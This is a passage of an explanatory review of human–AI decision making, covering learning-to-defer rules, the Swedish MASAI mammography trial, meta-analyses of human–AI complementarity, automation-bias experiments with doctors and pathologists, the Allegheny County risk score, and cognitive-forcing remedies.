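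The choice therefore depends on *c*, the number of needless stops that would be as bad as one missed harm. Measured in needless stops, the errors total 12*c* + 55 under re-examination and 6*c* + 159 under stopping every order that either objects to. Re-examination has the lowest total of the five policies when *c* is between about 1.5 and 17, and stopping whenever either objects has the lowest when *c* is higher. Accepting 17 needless stops to avoid one missed harm is easily justified if the drug might kill the patient, but probably not if it might cause a rash, particularly if a needless stop leaves someone in pain overnight.

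These results depend on an assumption about the doctor's second look. If she caught only five of the 24 harmful orders and still stopped 10 more safe ones, she would make 80 errors, more than if she had never seen the flags, even though the adviser would be as accurate as before. The separate accuracies of a person and an adviser are therefore not enough to predict how well they will do together. Someone also has to measure how the person responds to the advice.

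### Learning when to defer

Under all these policies, the hospital chooses in advance how to divide the work. A program can also learn which cases to decide and which to hand to a person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer.

A simple version hands over a case whenever the program is unsure of its answer. This wastes the person's time on cases where she would be no better, and it never asks her about cases in which the program is fairly confident but she is nearly always right. A better rule has to take account of both. Let *x* be what the program sees of a case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the program's answer and *m* the person's. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the program defers and 0 if it decides, and let ℓ be the cost of a wrong answer. The program then tries to minimise the average of

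(1 − *r*(*x*)) · ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) · ℓ(*m*, *y*).

Only one of the two terms counts in any case. If the program decides, it pays for its own mistakes, and if it defers, it pays for the person's. When all mistakes cost the same, the best rule is to defer if

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) > max over *k* of P(*y* = *k* | *x*).

The program compares the chance that the person is right about a case that looks like *x* with the chance that its own best answer is right. If some mistakes are worse than others, it compares expected losses instead.

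Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train an ordinary classification program to follow this rule. They added "defer" to the answers the program could give. In training, the program was rewarded for the correct answer in every case, and also for "defer" in each case the human expert had got right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this procedure leads to the best rule.

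The rule gives a troubling result in the hospital. Suppose the program's only input is whether an order is flagged. Of the 200 flagged orders, 80 are harmful, so its best prediction is that a flagged order is safe, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The doctor is right about 170 of the 200, or 85 per cent, so the program defers to the doctor. Of the 800 unflagged orders, 780 are safe. Approving them all is right 97.5 per cent of the time, against 94.4 per cent for the doctor, so the program decides these orders itself. The hospital therefore stops an order only if the adviser flags it and the doctor objects, which is the policy with 50 errors and 44 missed harms. The program applied the rule correctly, and the fault lies in the assumption that all mistakes are equally serious.

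The division reverses when errors are weighted realistically. Once a missed harm counts as more than about five needless stops, the program should stop all the flagged orders itself and leave the unflagged ones to the doctor, so that an order is stopped if either objects. But re-examination would still be better until a missed harm counts as about 17 needless stops. Deferral can't produce re-examination because it lets only one party decide each case, and re-examination depends on the doctor reconsidering orders the program has flagged.

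Deferral also needs records of both the person's own answer and the right answer. For the orders it stopped, the hospital would need a source of right answers other than outcomes, perhaps a panel of specialists. The estimate of the doctor's accuracy may also go out of date when staff change or when she sees only the hard cases. Some organisations instead give a program more authority as it agrees with people more often, but agreement shows only that it makes the same decisions as they do.

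Broken legs also remain a problem. The rule can learn that doctors do better than the program on a class of cases, such as patients in acute pain, if the class can be identified from *x*. It can't identify an apparently routine case in which the patient has just told her doctor something important that isn't in *x*. A deferring program also makes the decision itself in the cases it keeps, so it is no longer an adviser in those cases.

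### Narrowing the options

Straitouri and colleagues tried a different arrangement, in which the person makes every decision but the machine limits what she can choose. It resembles level 3 on the scale of automation, except that she can't go back to the full list. They tested it on 1,600 people recruited online, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire.

The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random from the remaining burning tiles to their neighbours. A program trained on the game scored each burning tile by how useful it would be to put out. The system scaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and added a small random boost to all but the highest. It then offered the player the tile with the highest score and any others whose scores were within *ε* of it. At *ε* = 0 the player could in practice choose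 only the highest-scoring tile, while at *ε* = 1 she could choose any burning tile.

The researchers didn't know in advance how much freedom would work best. They proved that the average result changes smoothly with *ε*, so a result at one value helps estimate the results at nearby values. A search procedure can therefore try a few settings, drop the ranges that do badly and divide the promising ones more finely. In simulations based on the recorded games, their procedure came closer to the best setting than one that spread the same number of trials evenly.

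Players did best at an *ε* of about 0.1, where they could usually choose only among tiles the program rated almost equally. Their average reward, which fell with each tile that caught fire, was about 30 per cent better than that of people playing freely and 2.3 per cent better than the program's own. They achieved this complementarity without having to judge when to trust the machine, which people often do badly.

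The advantage over the program is small and may be somewhat exaggerated. Straitouri and colleagues report it for the setting that did best among dozens in the same set of games, so chance probably contributed to its lead. They also call the task a toy and warn that the result may not carry over to other tasks. Both the player and the program saw the whole map, so the experiment did not test what happens when the person has information the program lacks. In medicine, such missing information could be the main danger. If a hospital offered only the three drugs its program rated highest, a doctor who knew that all three had made her patient ill would need a way to prescribe a different one.

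### A divided workload in Swedish breast screening

The largest trial of a working division of labour took place in Sweden. Women there have regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast) between the ages of 40 and 74, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the MASAI trial, software first gave each mammogram a risk score, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*.

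The software therefore determined how much human attention each woman's mammogram would get. In terms of the four stages, image analysis was highly automated, but radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the earlier results, in which radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44 per cent less reading. But a screening programme can find more cancers without preventing much illness, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström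 and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the new arrangement was acceptably close to the old one, and had decided beforehand to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the arrangement narrowly passed. Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers against 93, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

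The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret. With AI support, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Without it, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

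In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praised the MASAI trial but noted that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced readers. A software update can also change how many radiologists look at a cancer, even if the hospital keeps the same rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, the remaining 12.9 or 6.5 per cent would have had only one reader.

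MASAI did not test complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. It showed that one radiologist with software can replace two radiologists for many mammograms without an obvious loss, which matters a great deal where radiologists are scarce. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added software as a third reader instead of using it to replace a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it out. This worked better than conventional reading. The method is close to the re-examination policy in the invented hospital, and neither reduces anyone's workload.

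### Do people and machines usually do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between participants.

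On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (95 per cent interval, 0.39 to 0.07 worse). Combinations therefore commonly showed augmentation, meaning they beat people alone, but not complementarity, meaning they beat both people alone and AI alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because the better of two measured scores is often higher partly by chance, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

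When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns in experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 per cent.

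Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine, which fits the bird and hotel results. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result depended on the person's judgement of the advice. The invented doctor is in the more promising situation, because she makes fewer errors than her adviser.

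Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which a language model did better alone than physicians did with its help. Physicians working through written cases scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases leave out most of the facts that only a doctor in the room with the patient would notice.

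Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text or images) with 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

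AI agents did almost all the work of this second analysis, from finding the papers to copying out the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on a different company's model repeated samples of the work and agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the figure of 0.53 may be too high. Still, two analyses with almost no experiments in common reached the same result, and errors are unlikely to explain that agreement.

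There is much less evidence about how to divide the work. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three gave them separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the person and the AI together did 0.22 standard deviations better than either alone, but the interval ran from 0.42 worse to 0.87 better. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

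The typical experiment may also be flawed. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants usually had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Under the usual conditions, people can only guess when to trust an adviser, based on how plausible its advice sounds.

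When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants saw both, the combination did 0.30 better, although the interval for that figure included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between them may explain these results. If Berger and colleagues are right, a hospital should tell its doctors how their patients fared after each disputed warning. It could do so only when the doctor overrode the warning and the patient took the drug.

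## How people respond to right and wrong advice

An adviser improves decisions only if people tend to follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In the 1990s, when airliners were getting computers that monitored the flight and reported problems, psychologists began to study how well people do this.

### Two errors from the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues introduced the idea of automation bias and distinguished two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the computer didn't report it.

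In a 1998 study, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not carrying out a change of altitude. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures, although their instruments showed them. The simulator also displayed a false message that an engine was on fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and most later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

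The next experiment, published in 1999, had a comparison group. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks while watching a set of gauges, and half also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid did not announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time. Those with only the gauges responded 97 per cent of the time, so the events were easy to notice. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

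Doctors make errors of commission with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases.

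In the invented hospital, a doctor who cancelled every flagged order would make 120 errors of commission, because 120 of the 200 flags are wrong. Errors of omission are harder to see. Under the re-examination policy, the doctor misses 12 harmful orders, six with flags and six without. This assumes that she reads unflagged orders as carefully as she did before the hospital installed the adviser, and so catches 14 of the 20 harmful ones. If she caught only seven, she would miss 19 harmful orders. If she stopped reading unflagged orders, she would miss 26, only four fewer than she misses without an adviser.

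*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful advice reduced the harm from wrong advice on balance but led to more missed cases.

### Complacency, anchoring and aversion

Complacency means checking too little because a system has usually been right. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Those who had only the engines to watch noticed nearly all the failures, which suggests that complacency depends on how people divide their attention between tasks. Checking less is sometimes reasonable. In the invented hospital, only 20 of the 800 unflagged orders are harmful, so a doctor with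 a full ward can do more good with her time than by reading each one twice.

Anchoring can affect people who do check the advice. They start from the number they were given and adjust it too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After spinning it, they asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

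Algorithm aversion leads people to make the opposite mistake and reject good advice after seeing the adviser err. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that most evidence of aversion comes from predictions about the future, such as sales or students' grades. Even the best forecaster is often wrong about these, so users see many errors. Most evidence of automation bias comes from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists and someone could in principle find it.

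A hospital that sees only its doctors' final decisions can't easily tell complacency from anchoring. When a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, the hospital would also need to know whether she opened the patient's file. Complacency is the likely cause if she didn't, while anchoring is more likely if she read the file and still stayed close to the recommendation.

### How far advice moves a judgement

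When a judgement is a number, researchers often measure the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that tumour cells make up 30 per cent of the cells in a tissue sample. A program estimates 18 per cent, and she settles on 24. Her weight of advice is (24 − 30) / (18 − 30) = 0.5, which means she moved halfway to the program's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate, 1 if she had adopted the program's, and negative if she had moved away from the program's. If her first estimate had also been 18, the measure would be undefined.

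We can't tell from the weight whether she was right to move. If the true share is 20 per cent, her error fell from 10 points to 4. If the true share is 28 per cent, her error rose from 2 points to 4, and she might wrongly reject the sample for one common method of DNA sequencing because her new estimate is below the method's 25 per cent minimum.

The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate it is. Suppose the pathologist's errors and the program's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If *s* is the standard deviation of her errors and *a* that of the program's, the best weight for the program's estimate is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²). The weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate and 0.8 if the program's typical error is half of hers. If both tend to make the same mistakes, combining their estimates helps less.

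People usually give advice too little weight by this standard. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 across studies of advice in general, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. The doctors' weighting could be too high, too low or about right, depending on how accurate the AI's estimates were compared with their own.

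### When following advice is right

It can make sense to follow advice that is usually wrong. In the invented hospital, only 40 per cent of the flags are right. A doctor who knew nothing else about a flagged order should still cancel it if a missed harm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless stop, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, the share of flags that are wrong. A doctor who has examined the patient may have other information that changes the decision.

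When advice is nearly always right, people may make more mistakes by rejecting it than by following it. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a program's help. They confirmed a correct diagnosis they had made without help in 4,327 cases and corrected a wrong one in 477, which together make up 91 per cent of the total. The program's prediction was wrong in only 120 cases, or 2.3 per cent. If both figures use the same standard of correctness, the pathologists gave at least 340 wrong diagnoses after seeing a right prediction, and they would have done better on these slides by copying the program every time, though they could not have known that in advance.

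A hospital therefore needs to measure separately how often its doctors accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because an overall reliance rate combines the two. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians.

The same group of people can trust wrong advice and distrust right advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged how much they would trust answers from different AI models. With one reasoning model, they trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. Telling them to trust the model less would probably have led them to trust fewer wrong answers but distrust more right ones.

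### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and included 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

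Three physicians scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The physicians didn't know which group each participant was in.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

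These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half the cases in the second group came with unchanged advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, their reasoning scores differed by about 23 points on the cases with planted errors. Also, only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

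Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of false information rather than of automation. A doctor who reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis may reason badly whether it comes from a program, a textbook or a senior colleague. Evidence of automation bias would have to show that the wrong diagnosis does more damage when a machine supplies it.

The trial can't show whether it matters that the errors came from an AI, because its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, included only two groups, and both received advice from ChatGPT. Adding two groups could settle this. Both would read the same recommendations under the name of an experienced colleague, one group with the errors and the other without. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points, as they did with ChatGPT, the source would make no difference. If they lowered scores by 9 points, the remaining 5 would be the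 effect of automation.

To test whether physicians with partly wrong advice do worse than physicians working alone, a trial would need a group with no advice. An adviser that is wrong in half of its cases might still help overall if its other answers were good enough. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a separate trial of access to a language model among 60 physicians, but scores from separate trials are comparable only if the cases and the marking are the same.

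The objection is right that the trial cannot prove whether doctors deferred to a machine or merely believed a false statement. The distinction makes little difference to a patient, but it matters more to a hospital choosing a remedy, because warnings about AI may do little if doctors believe any well-written recommendation. Qazi's group has since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

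An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, found a much larger effect but had a similar gap in its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the program's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy, if any, came from losing a helpful suggestion rather than following a wrong one.

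### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would reject wrong advice if they could see its results. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

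The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

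| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Following the labels made the physicians less likely to discover the mistake. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison. But she treated about 11 of the patients with the other label, of whom about eight recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. That was fair evidence that the drug made no difference, but the physicians still gave it an average rating of 47.

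Some physicians may have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered. That percentage was 70, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to it in both experiments. This misunderstanding can't explain why the physicians rated the drug lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. Doctors learn to work within tested classifications and not to overturn them after a few dozen patients, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the patients. The instructions gave no information about whether the AI had been validated, so the physicians may have assumed it had. Deference explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the ratings, because the physicians could have based their ratings on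 the recoveries they had just seen.

The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human source, but Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users in a version of the task that did not present the labels as an AI's work. The physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability also had no detectable effect on how they treated the patients. Both results fit Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's suggestion that people may accept wrong information whether or not it comes from a machine.

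### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with a program's estimates. For half the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds. The program was real and was highly accurate on about half the images.

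The experts became more accurate with the program's help. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers measured automation bias by counting the estimates that an expert moved from the correct side of the 25 per cent threshold to the wrong side, where the program's estimate also was. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7 per cent), split evenly between the 280 made with the countdown and the 280 made without it. In another 29 estimates, the experts moved from the wrong side to the correct side, where the program's estimate was.

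The program thus reduced the average error but caused slightly more bad switches than good ones at the threshold that matters for sequencing. The denominator of the 7 per cent figure includes all the images on which the program was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among its wrong predictions must have been higher.

However, no group of experts made the second set of estimates without the program. Visual estimates of this kind vary, so even if an expert ignored the program, their second estimate two weeks later might have crossed the threshold by chance. Some of the 38 cases may therefore be unrelated to automation.

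The same problem affects the study's measures of anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that can't be negative:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|).

Suppose an expert first estimates 30 per cent, the program estimates 18, and she changes her answer to 36. The original measure gives −0.5, because she moved away from the advice, but this version gives 6 / (18 + 6) = 0.25. The reported average of 0.51 may therefore include a good deal of ordinary variation. The researchers also used a regression, which gave the experts' first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the program's a weight of 0.44. But if the program was roughly right, its estimates would help to predict an expert's second, independent estimate even if she had never seen them.

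Under the countdown, the average reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The wrong switches also led to larger errors, averaging 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the paper concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The difference in errors could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 wrong switches and the errors varied widely.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

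These experiments used invented patients or images, and recent studies of doctors at work provide less evidence about how they handle wrong advice. For *Redefining intelligence*, a researcher sat beside a dermatologist in a Dutch hospital who was using a program that estimates the risk of skin cancer from photographs of moles. The dermatologist had recognised one mole as harmless and pointed to the program's low percentage as confirmation. Doctors probably often use advice this way, but one observation can't show how often the doctor and the program are both wrong when they agree. The figures for unresolved red alerts in Penda's Kenyan clinics don't separate right alerts from wrong ones.

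Better field evidence comes from an older accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for the workers who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide which calls to investigate. Two statistical models used the county's records to predict whether a child would be placed outside the home and whether someone would call about the child again. The worker saw one score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gave to any child in the case. If a placement score reached 18, the screen marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

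Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, for example when looking up a family's past contact with public services, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. The share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases that the models would mark as mandatory when working properly.

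The workers also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the error made the score too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After the investigations, social workers accepted for services more than half of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

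De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the workers could often identify wrong scores and override them. The figures show that the workers used other information, but they may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who read the family's history and never looked at the score would also investigate more of the cases that should have scored higher. The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates.

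The recalculated score is only a prediction. Being accepted for services is closer to an outcome, but it is another official's decision, made only for families the county investigated.

### What the call workers knew

The call workers had information about the family that didn't depend on the score. They had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which showed the family's history correctly even when the tool had counted it as zero. Many had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The tool didn't show the reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the factors behind the score could have exposed the fault, or could have persuaded workers that they didn't need to read the records themselves.

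The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. They could look up medical facts, but the patients were invented, so they couldn't question or examine them. Participants in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had only the labels and the recoveries. The pathologists looked at the same images as the program, but they had to count by eye, in a kind of counting that people do badly.

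Independent information isn't always enough to make people reject wrong advice. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew to be right, but still followed the aid when it contradicted them, possibly because reading the gauges was an extra check while they were busy with other tasks. The call workers, by contrast, had to listen to the caller to do their job, so they learned much of what they needed without setting out to check the score. The errors also differed in how easy they were to notice. A family's missing history is easy to recognise with the file open, while the planted errors in the Pakistani trial were part of otherwise competent medical advice.

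This explanation is plausible but untested, because the county didn't vary any of these conditions. A trial could vary one of them by giving all its physicians the same wrong recommendation and letting only half of them question an actor playing the patient. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether workers hired after the county introduced the tool, who had never screened calls without a score, would depart from wrong scores as often.

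## Ways to protect independent judgement

Allegheny County's call workers probably resisted many wrong scores because their job required them to learn about the family anyway. Designers have tried to create this kind of independence by asking people to decide before they see the advice, showing them how reliable it is, explaining it, delaying it, and training people to question it. Each method is meant to make people reject more wrong advice, but it may also make them reject more correct advice.

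### Why both rates matter

When the hypothetical doctor re-examines flagged orders, she stops 74 of the 80 harmful orders and 16 of the 120 safe ones. She would have stopped six of those 16 without any flag. Suppose the hospital tries two remedies, and each reduces the number of safe orders she stops from 16 to six. One helps her tell correct flags from incorrect ones, while the other only makes her more suspicious of all flags.

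| | Right flags followed (of 80) | Wrong flags followed (of 120) | Harmful orders missed | Safe orders stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74 | 16 | 12 | 55 | 67 |
| Better discrimination | 74 | 6 | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| General suspicion | 64 | 6 | 22 | 45 | 67 |

To tell the two remedies apart, the hospital needs to measure both how often she follows wrong flags and how often she overrides correct ones. The remedies would look equally good if it counted only the wrong flags she followed. If it counted only total errors, general suspicion would seem to have no effect, even though it lets ten more harmful orders through while preventing ten needless stops.

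People can follow wrong advice less often by following all advice less often. To reject wrong advice while still following right advice, they need a way to tell the two apart, such as more information about the case or a more careful look at it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to reason about the case. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before they had AI. An advisory system usually does it by having the person record a decision before the advice appears. The person can then assess the evidence without being anchored to the advice, and if their decision differs from the advice, they know that something needs checking.

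In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main ingredient.

Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that was low. Of the three forcing designs, one made people decide first and then revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

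| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions on which the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64 to 48 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, people given forcing still did much worse than those who had no AI, and their overall results hardly changed. One possible reason is that they also made less use of right advice (bottom row), though Buçinca and colleagues did not test that five-point difference and it may be due to chance. They also found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so the experiment is only weak evidence for deciding first in particular.

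They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their figures support this for the complete task, which included choosing a replacement. But when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups about equally in finding the right ingredient. The success rate rose from 8 to 29 per cent among those who enjoy such thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest.

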